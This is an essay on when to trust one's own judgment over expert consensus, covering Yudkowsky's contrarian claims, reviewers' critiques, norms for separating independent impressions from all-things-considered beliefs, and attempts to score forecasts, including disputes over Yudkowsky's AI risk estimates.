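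Yudkowsky hadn't worked out the criticism himself; he had learned about Japan's case mainly from Scott Sumner's blog. He later found that Ben Bernanke and several Nobel laureates had published similar criticisms, and that earlier Japanese governments had pressed Japan's central bank to change course. The usual theory behind the criticism is that employers rarely cut wages, so when people spend less, firms lay off workers instead. A central bank can raise spending by creating more money, and so put the idle workers back to work. Yudkowsky's theory of institutions explained how such a mistake could last. The bank's governors earned nothing extra if the economy grew, and investors who saw the mistake could allow for it in the price of Japanese shares but couldn't change the policy.

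In 2013, less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with John, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money, aiming for 2 percent inflation. The bank had a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and was under heavy pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky reported the result as a success. He wrote that Japan's real gross domestic product (RGDP), its total output adjusted for inflation, grew by 2.3 percent immediately afterward, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP".

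In 2023 Matthew Barnett checked this against official statistics in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. He found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the worldwide recession that began in 2008. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, but he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Unemployment fell, though he found it hard to see an effect of the new policy in the figures. Prices rose briefly in April 2014, almost certainly because the government had raised the sales tax. Otherwise Japan had no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022, nine years after the bank began aiming for it.

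Barnett objects that Yudkowsky presented the episode as confirmation, and referred to it repeatedly in the book, when the data don't show the effect Yudkowsky described. He doesn't think the bank was wrong to create more money, and he knows of no strong disagreement between himself and Sumner.

In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that Yudkowsky's opinion had never really been tested, because the bank didn't loosen its policy enough to produce inflation. This may be true. Between 2013 and 2017 the economy grew slowly, by about 2 percent a year before adjusting for inflation and 1 percent after. But the bank did create a great deal of money to try to raise inflation, so it tried the policy, though perhaps not forcefully enough. If the policy was too weak to test the theory, the theory may still be correct, but the book can no longer use this example as evidence that an amateur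 saw what the professionals had missed.

A better growth figure for 2013 wouldn't have settled the matter either, because it can't show how fast Japan would have grown under the old policy. Share prices are more informative, because they rose sharply as soon as investors learned that the bank would create more money. This suggests that Yudkowsky was right about what investors believed. But prices could have risen partly because a weaker yen increases the yen value of exporters' foreign earnings, so the rise doesn't show that the country gained trillions of dollars.

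Yudkowsky knew that the test also favored him because governments are most likely to adopt an outsider's most respectable ideas. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* gave an example. Suppose someone proposes 50 policies, governments adopt 10, and 8 of those work. The proposer's success rate looks like 80 percent. But if governments avoided another 30 because experts could see that those would be disastrous, the real success rate is much lower, and the proposer will never find out.

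### Treating winter depression with more light

Yudkowsky's other main example was treating his wife Brienne's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. The standard treatment is to sit in front of a bright lamp called a lightbox. In 2014 she tried a small one for an hour a day without success, although spending winter in Chile, where it was summer, did help. Yudkowsky reasoned that if sunlight worked and the lightbox didn't, she needed more light. He hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom, each as bright as an ordinary 60-watt bulb. The bedroom lights came on at 7:30 a.m., before she woke.

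The arrangement was not brighter than a lightbox in the sense that matters to the eye. A standard box gives 10,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface, for about half an hour a day. The apartment reached only about 2,000 lux, but it did so all day:

```
lightbox:    10,000 lux × 0.5 hours  =   5,000 lux-hours
apartment:    2,000 lux × 10 hours   =  20,000 lux-hours
```

(The ten hours are an assumption.) If Yudkowsky had found a better treatment, its advantage may have been the length of exposure.

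He had searched the internet for studies of this idea and found none. He thought it quite possible that nobody had tested it, even if doctors had no good reason to avoid it, because researchers have little to gain from an unusual treatment that anyone can build from household bulbs. He later bought a used textbook on the disorder for $6 and found no study of the idea there either. Even then, he would have bet only at close to even odds that no researcher anywhere had tried it.

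Yudkowsky reports that the lights mostly cured his wife's symptoms in the winter of 2015. The following winter, she spent most of her time under fewer lights and was partly cured. This is encouraging, and the weaker result with fewer lights is what one would expect if the lights were responsible. But she is only one patient, she knew what treatment she was getting, and the severity of depression can change from year to year for other reasons. Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying for other severe cases that had resisted treatment.

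In 2022, Julia Sandkühler and her colleagues published a randomized trial of nearly the same idea, with 62 patients, in the journal Brain and Behavior. One group used a very brightly lit room at home for at least six hours a day over four weeks. The other sat at a standard lightbox for 30 minutes a day. Both groups improved considerably, and by similar amounts. Within the bright-room group, patients who received more light tended to improve more, though the researchers treated this as exploratory. The trial had no placebo group, and it didn't focus on people like Brienne whom lightboxes had already failed. The results suggest that bright rooms are a reasonable treatment, but don't show that they are clearly better than lightboxes.

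Yudkowsky's decision to buy the bulbs was sensible whatever later trials find. They cost about $600. If another four months in Chile would have cost $6,000, a 10 percent chance of avoiding the trip was enough to justify buying them, and he could take them down if they failed. He didn't have to believe that the idea would probably work, or that he understood depression better than psychiatrists did. By contrast, nobody could cheaply test the Japanese central bank's policy, so he could only decide whom to believe.

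### Choosing between experts

Yudkowsky thinks that his readers can succeed as contrarians in three ways. A person might substantially advance human knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, she might combine existing ideas into something that works better for her than the best standard advice, as he did with the lights. Much more often, she can follow a dispute between experts and pick the right side, as he believed he had done with Japan.

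Yudkowsky argues that picking the right expert takes far less work than becoming one, just as it's easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometer race than to win it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a spectator can look up the runners' earlier times, and everyone will agree on who finished first. A layperson comparing two economists may have neither advantage. Yudkowsky did use something similar to earlier times when he watched which bloggers made correct short-term predictions before trusting their views on Japan.

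In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), a review of Yudkowsky's book, Robin Hanson accepts the case for acting on one's own behalf but rejects most of the rest. He adds some simpler examples, such as drivers, who can often find better routes with a map than by following official road signs because local residents press officials to direct traffic elsewhere. He also says that financial advisers recommend active investment too often and that doctors recommend treatment too often. In each case a person can do better by avoiding the institution with the bad incentive. But everyone could agree about this, so it doesn't explain why experts disagree, or why Yudkowsky's readers should be able to tell which of them is right. Hanson concludes that the book is "two separate books", an excellent one about institutions and a much weaker one about disagreement.

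The weaker book depends on signs of good judgment. Yudkowsky expects to do better than people who haven't studied Bayes's rule, practiced avoiding sunk costs or worked to correct their biases. In an accompanying essay he points out that, for any given bias, about 10 percent of undergraduates don't show it in laboratory tests, and he doesn't think it would be especially hard to match them with practice. Hanson answers that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that these signs go with better judgment in practice, or that the effect is large enough to justify the disagreements he has in mind. Someone who takes sides between economists also has to judge better than those economists, not just better than the average undergraduate.

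Hanson makes an exception for people trying to achieve a big advance. They may need the habit of questioning the usual accounts, and if only unusually good reasoners have much chance of success, it can make sense for them to work on the assumption that they are unusually good. He would prefer them to confine that assumption to their own subject, if they can. This exception supports Yudkowsky's confidence about his own research more than his confidence about central banking.

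### Anyone can tell a story about incentives

A man who believes vaccines are poison can claim that drug companies pay for the research, that doctors who speak up lose their jobs, and that parents have no way to make themselves heard. This story includes all three of Yudkowsky's causes. If a correct contrarian and a crank can tell such a story equally well, hearing it has a likelihood ratio of about 1:1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

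Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes her self-skepticism even slightly can find an argument of this kind against almost any institution, and that a person who finds failure everywhere can't tell which institutions are really failing. He suggests testing the cynical explanation by checking its predictions. For instance, if the babies died because parents don't really care about newborns, few parents would go to extraordinary trouble to save them. But some drove for hours every month to fetch fish-oil formula from Boston.

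He worries less that a crank could misuse his method. Programmers say that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code, and he thinks the same is true of rules for thinking. A rule strict enough to stop every crank would also stop everyone else from thinking well. That answer is reasonable for someone designing rules, but it doesn't help a reader who has found a convincing argument against the experts and wants to know whether she is the crank.

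Several reviewers raised this gap. Alexander granted that Yudkowsky's readers are probably more rational than average, but compared the advice to an investment guide that tells people to buy lots of stocks and is addressed only to Warren Buffett. Another *Book review* (2017), on the Bayesian Investor blog, argued that people who claim to detect such failures should have decent evidence that they are above average. A commenter under Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that many people see themselves as the only disinterested seekers of truth, and that the interesting ones are usually right about it in at least a few cases. He thought they were worth hearing, especially if one can predict from the topic when they will be right. Hanson's best guess was that Yudkowsky believes he and his associates care about the truth while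 others mostly pursue status. Hanson noted that people on many sides of many disputes say the same about their opponents.

What would help is evidence that a crank can't produce as easily as a correct contrarian can. Suppose that 100 outsiders reject the consensus in fields with bad incentives, and 10 of them are right. All 100 can describe the incentives, so the description leaves each with a 10 percent chance. Now have each of them make public forecasts. On each one, an outsider who is right about the field succeeds 80 percent of the time, and one who is wrong succeeds 20 percent of the time. If the forecasts are independent, the expected numbers who get every forecast right are:

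| Forecasts so far | Right about the field | Wrong about the field | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 88% |

An outsider with one success is still more likely to be wrong than right. Three successes are fairly impressive if someone else chose the questions and scored the answers. Otherwise, she may remember her successes and forget the rest, or misread a result she expected to be good. Yudkowsky's account of Japan was presented as a success throughout a book, and more than five years passed before Barnett published his comparison with the official figures.

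A bet against someone who disagrees meets both conditions, because the opponent has a reason to reject an easy question and to check the answer. John's winning bet on AI was more useful to Yudkowsky in this respect than the growth figures he chose himself. Hanson wants to go further and set up betting markets on disputed questions, so that anyone could see whether a contrarian had beaten the prevailing odds. He regrets that Yudkowsky seems more interested in betting as a personal virtue. A private bet teaches the two bettors something about their judgment, but a stranger deciding whether to trust one of them may never hear of it.

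## How can people think for themselves without ignoring what others believe?

Suppose a reader finishes the quantum essays 90 percent sure of many-worlds. She knows that most physicists favor something else, and taking this into account lowers her confidence to 40 percent. If a friend asks what she thinks, either number would be an honest answer. Rationalists and effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can) usually advise keeping track of both numbers.

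Her 90 percent is her independent impression, which is what she would believe if she set aside other people's disagreement. It can reflect the physicists' arguments, if she knows them, but not the fact that physicists hold their views. Her 40 percent is her all-things-considered belief, which also counts their opinions as evidence. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) recommends that people feel comfortable reporting an impression that differs from the experts', make clear which of the two they are reporting, and base their decisions on the all-things-considered belief. His own impression was that a permanent dystopia might be more likely than human extinction and deserved more attention. Few people who had thought a lot about such risks agreed, so he moved some way toward the more common view and let the adjusted belief guide his research and career.

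These norms don't settle how far people should move toward others' views, which is what Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about. One person may drop from 90 percent confidence to 40 and another from 90 to 89, and both can be following Aird's advice. The advice lets them exchange information without first agreeing on how modest to be.

### How one opinion gets counted twice

Suppose Anna's impression is that a claim is 80 percent likely, while Ben and Carla each think it is 40 percent likely. Anna speaks first. Ben and Carla each average her number with their own and report 60 percent. An observer who hears all three and takes an average gets a higher number than the impressions support:

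```
reports:      (80 + 60 + 60) / 3  ≈  67 percent
impressions:  (80 + 40 + 40) / 3  ≈  53 percent
```

Anna's opinion makes up all of her own report and half of each of the others, so it has two thirds of the weight in the observer's average. The result also depends on who speaks first. If Ben had started, Anna would have reported 60 percent and Carla 40, and the observer's average would have been 47.

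It was reasonable for Ben and Carla to listen to Anna, but they should not have passed on the result as if it were an independent judgment. They could have reported 40 percent, or reported 60 percent and explained that Anna's estimate had half the weight, so that the observer could work back to 40.

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a silly example. Jemima says that people whose names start with J are generally very smart. Mark finds this odd but assumes she knows more about it, so he agrees. Mary hears that they both believe it and agrees too. Bill then hears the claim from all three and thinks he has three pieces of evidence, though all of it comes from Jemima's experience.

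Averaging people's impressions can be misleading, even when the impressions are honest. Suppose two people both start with odds of 1:6 on a claim. One finds evidence that brings her to 2:1. The other finds separate evidence that brings him to 1:2. If she averages their opinions, she will become less confident. But his evidence moved him from 1:6 to 1:2, so it favors the claim by 3:1. She should therefore multiply her own odds by three to get 6:1, or 86 percent, even though he is less confident than she is. She could not work this out from his percentage alone.

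### How the distinction developed

On 12 April 2008, Rolf Nelson, a reader of Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before she factors in other people's. Finney (2008) took up the problem the same day in *Naming beliefs*. He was the blog's defender of following the majority, but even he thought such opinions were arguably more helpful to know than ones already adjusted for other people's. This makes sense, because a majority view is only worth following if enough people worked out their own answers before anyone counted them.

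According to *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky suggested that name and Anna Salamon seconded it. Hanson preferred "independent belief" or "first impression", and they reached no clear agreement.

Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, gave a social purpose to the distinction between impressions and beliefs. People wash their hands partly to protect others, and similar habits might stop bad ideas from spreading even when nobody knows which ideas are bad. They considered a rule that people should pass on only what they have checked themselves, but thought people would lose a great deal by following it, since a person can check very little. If people instead keep impressions and beliefs separate, they can use each other's evidence without mistaking their own evidence, repeated back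 to them, for confirmation.

Hanson found this the most promising concrete suggestion in the post, but he asked where the boundary lies. If he recently looked something up in an encyclopedia, and someone else vaguely remembers doing so long ago, does each have an impression or a belief? Another commenter mentioned Eastern Pomo, a Native American language of California, in which a verb's ending shows whether the speaker knows something directly, senses it without seeing it, infers it or has heard it from others. Hardly anyone's impression of many-worlds would count as direct knowledge, since readers take the experimental results on trust. So in practice, an impression excludes other people's verdicts on the disputed question but still includes much other secondhand information.

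People rarely used the terms for several years. In 2017 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, wrote about keeping track records of impressions. The same year, Lewis distinguished his credence "by my lights" from his credence "all things considered" in his defense of modesty. Track records of impressions are useful because someone who copies good forecasters will score well even if her own judgment is poor. An outsider who wants to use successful forecasts to show that she isn't a crank has to base them on her own impressions.

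### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

Some impressions are such weak evidence that they are hardly worth reporting. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone who meets a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unwelcome. Alexander thinks most people are wise not to. When Alexander read books that rewrote ancient history, he found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that his feeling of being convinced was almost worthless as evidence on this subject, and he sided with the professors.

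The reason comes from Bayes's rule. Suppose that one in a hundred revisionist theories of ancient history is right. A layperson finds 90 percent of the right theories convincing, but she also finds 80 percent of the wrong ones convincing, because she doesn't know which facts their authors left out. A specialist is convinced by 90 percent of the right theories and only 2 percent of the wrong ones. After each reads a book and finds it convincing, the odds that it is right are:

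```
layperson:   1 × 0.90  :  99 × 0.80   =  0.9 : 79.2   (about 1 percent)
specialist:  1 × 0.90  :  99 × 0.02   =  0.9 : 1.98   (about 31 percent)
```

A layperson and a specialist may feel equally sure while reading the same book. The layperson should keep about the same view she started with, even if she can't say what is wrong with the book, while the specialist should take it seriously.

This habit is less suitable for everyday questions, where people find out when they are wrong. A driver who accepts a bad argument about what is wrong with her car will find out when it still doesn't start. Interpretations of quantum mechanics are more like ancient history, since no experiment will show a reader that she has accepted the wrong one. She can tell others that she finds Yudkowsky's case convincing, but it would help them to know whether she has read a good case for a rival interpretation.

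### Taking the experts' evidence without their conclusions

People who give experts a lot of weight still have to decide what to take from them. In *Deference for Bayesians*, Halstead (2021) advises people to accept what experts say about the published studies and treat it as one input to their own judgment. He thinks many experts show what the economist Bryan Caplan calls "myopic empiricism", relying too heavily on studies of the exact question and too little on theory, common sense and evidence from related subjects.

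Several of Halstead's examples come from the pandemic. In January 2021 the British government decided to give people their second vaccine dose after 12 weeks instead of 21 days, so that more people could get a first dose quickly. Bodies including the World Health Organization opposed this because the trial evidence was for the shorter gap. Halstead thought that anyone who knew how the immune system responds to other vaccines should have expected the longer gap to work, and he reports that later evidence confirmed it. Almost half of EU countries refused to give the AstraZeneca vaccine to people over 65, partly because the trial had included too few of them. Halstead thought it very unlikely that a vaccine that was 80 percent effective in younger people would stop working at that age.

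He applies the same reasoning to lockdowns. Some studies found that they had no effect, but the places with the worst outbreaks often imposed the strictest rules, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. He argues that unless the germ theory of disease is wrong, keeping people out of crowded pubs must prevent some infections. He also thinks light drinking in pregnancy is probably slightly harmful, because heavier drinking is very harmful and small effects are hard to detect. Nutrition research, by contrast, finds effects that are too large. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis calculated that its results, taken literally, imply that eating 12 hazelnuts a day would add 12 years to a person's life.

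Readers disputed both the examples and the explanation for experts' mistakes. Halstead had written that public health bodies claimed masks didn't work. One commenter pointed out that these bodies had recommended masks for infected people, and that news reports had shortened their advice to "masks don't work". People who want to overrule experts should first read what the experts said. Another commenter thought that motivated reasoning, selective publication and bad statistics might explain more of the mistakes than myopic empiricism does.

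A third commenter cited the philosopher Michael Strevens, who argues that science has been so effective because scientists agree to settle their disputes by observation alone. The commenter warned that common sense gives people more room to believe what they want. Halstead replied that nobody can avoid theory entirely. One can't apply a study of masks in the United States in 2020 to Manchester in 2021 without assuming that masks work the same way in both places.

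Halstead is right about that, but reasoning from mechanisms can also go badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased the death rate. Halstead chose cases in which he believes theory did better than the studies, so his list can't show how often this happens.

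His most disputed example is the minimum wage, which Lewis had used to argue for trusting economists over a student's textbook argument. Halstead thinks the economists who doubt that minimum wages reduce demand for labor have let noisy studies override good theory. He starts with a 98 percent probability that minimum wages reduce demand for labor, or odds of 49:1. He supposes that a study has a 30 percent chance of finding no effect if there is one, and a 70 percent chance if there isn't. After one study that finds no effect, the odds are

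49 × (0.30 / 0.70) = 21

or about 95 percent, so the study hardly matters. But almost all the work is done by the prior. Someone who started at 80 percent would end up at 63. Even at 98 percent, five such studies with independent errors would bring the probability down to about 41 percent.

One commenter called 98 percent extremely unreasonable for an amateur who had not studied the best counterarguments. Halstead answered that the figure was too low. Another commenter suggested that many employers have some power over local wages because people prefer to work near home, and such employers may not cut jobs when the law raises pay. Halstead had dismissed this possibility as obviously not the case in the labor market.

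In Aird's terms, the 98 percent looks like an independent impression. To turn it into an all-things-considered belief, Halstead also has to allow for the economists who know the same theory and are less sure. He discounts them because he thinks they reason badly about evidence. That may be true, but Lewis wanted people who make this kind of claim to support it by showing how they are better. Halstead doesn't claim that rationalists are better, and in the comments he largely agreed with a pessimistic view of their record.

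### What "outside view" came to mean

People can also defer without making that clear. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), who forecasts AI progress, recommended that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and describe what they are doing instead. He had noticed that people often told him something was unlikely on the outside view. When he asked what they meant, some had data on a set of similar past cases, but others only meant that the idea sounded weird.

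The term originally meant only reference class forecasting, which is predicting from similar past cases. By 2021 Kokotajlo had heard people, including himself, use it for extending a trend, combining several models, correcting for a suspected bias, and deferring to a survey or to the opinion of their community. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that reference classes help, but much less that people should dismiss an idea because it resembles science fiction.

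Kokotajlo also objected to a method that people wrongly attributed to Tetlock, in which a forecaster collects some outside views, adds an inside view only if she feels like an expert, and weights them all by intuition. In Kokotajlo's summary, Tetlock's good forecasters break a question into parts, look for a reference class for each part, adjust cautiously for the details, and start again from another angle. They need some idea of how something works before they can break it into parts, so even the first step draws on an inside view.

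One reader replied that most of the items on Kokotajlo's list belong together, since they rely on patterns rather than on an account of causes. Someone who defers to experts, for example, relies on how often experts are right. Yudkowsky doubted that banning the term "outside view" would help. He expected people to say "reference class forecasting" instead and keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted. He proposed that if a new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. By this rule, a person can predict how late she will buy Christmas presents this year from how late she bought them in other years. The rule is harder to apply to Hanson's forecast of AI-driven growth, because the transitions to farming and to industry already differ so much that AI might pass the test.

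Kokotajlo's advice is useful even if the old terms refer to something real. If someone says "on the outside view" when she means "most people I know think so", her listeners may mistake a borrowed opinion for data and count it twice.

### The dispute over deference in 2022

By 2022 some effective altruists suspected that their community was borrowing too many of its opinions. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, wrote that people readily gave forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. He suspected that few had worked out their own, and that most of the numbers might come from the same ten or so people. Averaging 200 independent forecasts would reduce the random error to about a fourteenth of one person's. If the 200 people were repeating ten people's forecasts in equal shares, averaging would reduce it only to about a third. The figure of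 ten is Clarke's guess, but his remedy takes little effort, since people only have to say whose forecast they are repeating.

Cotton-Barratt thinks deference is often right, because for most questions there is someone who would judge better than we do if she knew what we know. But that person may not know what we know. If Sarah defers to Aditi, who has better judgment, she may still make a worse decision than she would have made herself, because she can't explain her whole situation to Aditi. The problem is greatest when Sarah only guesses what Aditi would say from reading one of her articles. Deferring can also slow learning, since people find their mistakes faster when they act on their own ideas. And a person who forgets that she took a belief from someone else may not notice when she knows enough to reconsider it.

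Cotton-Barratt distinguishes adopting someone's belief from going along with them because of a role or an agreement. An employee can tell her boss, "I'm doing X because you told me to, but Y looks better to me," and so cooperate without changing her mind. He argued that effective altruists were too reluctant to ask for this kind of cooperation, and that groups which can't ask people to follow a plan will pressure them to believe in it.

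The philosopher Michael Plant found the essay "tone-deaf, indeed chilling". The community had recently gained a lot of money, and he thought its central organizations were pushing an agenda, so he heard the essay's advice to defer to authority as a demand for obedience. Cotton-Barratt answered that he wanted to prevent that, and he and others discussed calling deference to authority "delegating choices" instead. Plant's deeper complaint was about people who heard his arguments on measuring well-being, said they couldn't think of any objections, and deferred to GiveWell anyway.

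Those people were doing roughly what Alexander recommends. Whether they were right depends partly on whether GiveWell's researchers had already considered Plant's arguments. If they hadn't, Plant's listeners were relying on a judgment that nobody had made. The listeners could have kept following GiveWell's advice for now while telling GiveWell that they found the arguments convincing, which it would need to know to reconsider.

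Other participants disagreed about whether the community deferred too much or too little, and Ben Garfinkel questioned how far people should defer to Yudkowsky in particular. One person argued for less deference because experienced people had advised against founding FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose philanthropy looked enormously valuable at the time. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. Another participant thought people naturally give their own opinions too much weight, and that effective altruists had not yet corrected for this enough.

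*Ingroup Deference*, another forum post, argues that effective altruists generally have little reason to defer to one another, partly because a community can attract people who already share its unusual beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument and 100 accept it. Sixty of those 100 join a group that promotes the conclusion, along with 20 of the other 900. A newcomer will find that 75 percent of the group's members accept the argument, although only 10 percent of the people who heard it did. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* replied that a group's unusual beliefs can still deserve weight if they have a good record. He thought effective altruists had been more open than others to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and that these had increasingly come true.

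### Acting, researching and advising

A hiker is 95 percent sure that a mushroom is edible, but two experienced foragers tell her it is poisonous. She can still say that it looks edible to her, and they may learn something if she explains why, but she shouldn't eat it. When people have to act, they should use all their evidence, including what others think, which is why Aird bases his decisions on his all-things-considered belief.

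A commenter on Aird's post suggested that researchers act on their impressions instead. Suppose 100 researchers agree, after hearing each other out, that approach A has a 50 percent chance of being the right one, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. If they all work on A, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody is working on the right approach. If they follow their first impressions, perhaps 50 will choose A, 30 B and 20 C, and someone will be working on the right approach whichever it is.

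A researcher could reach the same result from her all-things-considered belief by noticing that the hundredth person on A will add very little. But she needs to know how many people are already working on each approach, and often nobody has counted. The commenter gave two more reasons to follow an impression, which were that people work harder on an approach that makes sense to them and understand it in more detail. Someone who borrows a conclusion without its reasons may not recognize the result that should make her give it up. Aird accepted both reasons but only partly accepted the argument about spreading out. He also agreed with the commenter that an outside incentive, such as a job offer, can be a good reason to work on what others consider important.

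An adviser has to consider how the other person will use the answer. Suppose a surgeon thinks an operation has a 90 percent chance of helping a patient, but she knows equally good colleagues would say 40 percent. If a committee is collecting separate opinions, she should say 90, because it will hear from her colleagues too. But the patient may ask nobody else. If she tells him only her own estimate, he will decide without knowing about the disagreement, so she should give him both numbers.

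Emrik, a commenter on *Deferring*, assigned these jobs to different people. Decision-makers should use every opinion they can get. Experts should protect their independent impressions so that others can safely defer to them, and explorers should look where few others look, even if this makes them wrong more often. The division is useful as long as listeners know which job a person is doing. Emrik called himself an explorer and warned readers that he was "not safe to defer to".

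### Do people follow these norms?

Some forecasters publicly separate the two kinds of belief, though there seems to be no good count of how often people do this. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. About nine months later, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the raw outputs of the group's forecasting model separately from Kokotajlo's all-things-considered forecast. This goes a step beyond Aird's distinction, because a model's output follows from its makers' assumptions, and they may think it has left something out even before they consider what other people believe.

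The group said it published the clarification because newspapers, including The Guardian, had made substantial errors in reporting how its forecasts had changed. Careful labels help only if the people who repeat a forecast keep them. The group's members are also unusually likely to follow such norms, since Kokotajlo had spent years arguing for clearer terms. Their practice is therefore weak evidence of what people do in ordinary conversation.

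## How have judgments made ahead of consensus turned out?

A person who remembers a few striking successes can sincerely believe she has a good record against the experts. To test this, someone has to write down her claims before anyone knows the outcomes, count the misses as well as the hits, and check how the experts did on the same claims.

Suppose a contrarian gives each of ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true, while the experts give each 10 percent. Three turn out to be true. A common way to score such forecasts is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then average the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes. Lower scores are better.

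```
contrarian (90%):  (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) / 10  =  0.57
experts (10%):     (3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10  =  0.25
flat 30%:          (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10  =  0.21
```

The experts did much better than the contrarian, but both were overconfident, since someone who said 30 percent every time would have beaten them. The evidence against the contrarian is far stronger. If the claims were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of coming true, as the experts said, three or more would come true about 7 percent of the time, so the experts may just have been unlucky. If each had a 90 percent chance, as the contrarian said, three or fewer would come true only about once in 110,000 attempts.

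A contrarian with a bad forecasting score can still be useful. Suppose she backs ten claims and three turn out to be true. Each claim costs $1 million to investigate, and each true one returns $5 million. Investors who believed the experts would have turned down all ten, while investors who believed her would have spent $10 million and received $15 million. Her probabilities were much too high, but she was right that the claims were worth investigating.

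Memory distorts counts of successes and failures in both directions. If someone has been right three times and wrong seven times, her admirers may remember all three successes and one failure, a success rate of 75 percent. Her critics may remember all seven failures and one success, a rate of about 13 percent. This can happen without anyone lying, and collecting more cases doesn't help if people keep choosing them the same way. Nearly every tally of rationalists' judgments has this problem, because someone who already admired or distrusted them compiled it afterward. Some claims, such as many-worlds, can't be scored yet, and others have been scored by the person who made them, as Yudkowsky did with the Bank of Japan.

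### Garfinkel's list of bad forecasts

In spring 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". That June, Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that readers shouldn't give this estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He listed six examples from Yudkowsky's record, which he acknowledged were "cherry-picked".

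In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it and might destroy the planet, unless somebody built a superintelligence first. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It was also designing a programming language called Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived by the predicted dates, and Flare did not solve those problems.

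The third example was Yudkowsky's side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. He pictured a small team that would find some deep insights and, with little computing power, write an AI able to reprogram itself. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that it might take years to reach the critical point. Garfinkel notes this in a footnote but still considers the forecast extreme. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and data, which turned out to matter enormously. But he had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end.

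In the remaining examples, Garfinkel criticized Yudkowsky's arguments or his attitude to his record. He thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too much on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some quantity. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected that almost any behavior maximizes something, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI will do. Garfinkel had also seen no sign that Yudkowsky took his earlier mistakes into account.

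One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's high-school essay. Yudkowsky had been about 20, and he told readers on his website to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. The 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was "only a guess". The commenter still agreed with Yudkowsky about sudden AI progress and coherence, so those examples were disagreements rather than failed predictions.

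The commenter is right about the count, since the list contains two forecasts that clearly failed and a third that looks much worse than it did in 2008. How to judge the other items depends on whether readers accept Garfinkel's criticisms. Youth is a weaker excuse, because Yudkowsky had acted on these beliefs by founding an institute, and the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current one about AI. As another participant pointed out, disowning an old opinion doesn't remove the bad prediction from someone's record. But it does matter whether they have learned from the mistake. In a later essay, Yudkowsky quoted his 1999 forecast that "nanowar" would come before 2015 and said he had been plainly wrong, but he didn't explain how much the experience should lower his confidence about AI.

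The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected on different grounds, arguing that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but had also been one of the best thinkers in the world on a very hard subject. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and people without one have mostly avoided big claims. He recommended correcting for the overconfidence, for instance by treating Yudkowsky's 90 percent as 45, while still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without giving unusually accurate probabilities.

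They also disagreed about how much accuracy matters. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about funding AI research. Another commenter replied that the real gap was far larger. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. At 50 percent, it matters in half of all cases, so work on pandemics is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo objected that someone who adopts Yudkowsky's probability should also adopt his pessimism about what money can do to make AI safe. That is fair, but the funder then has two probabilities to get right, which makes accuracy more important.

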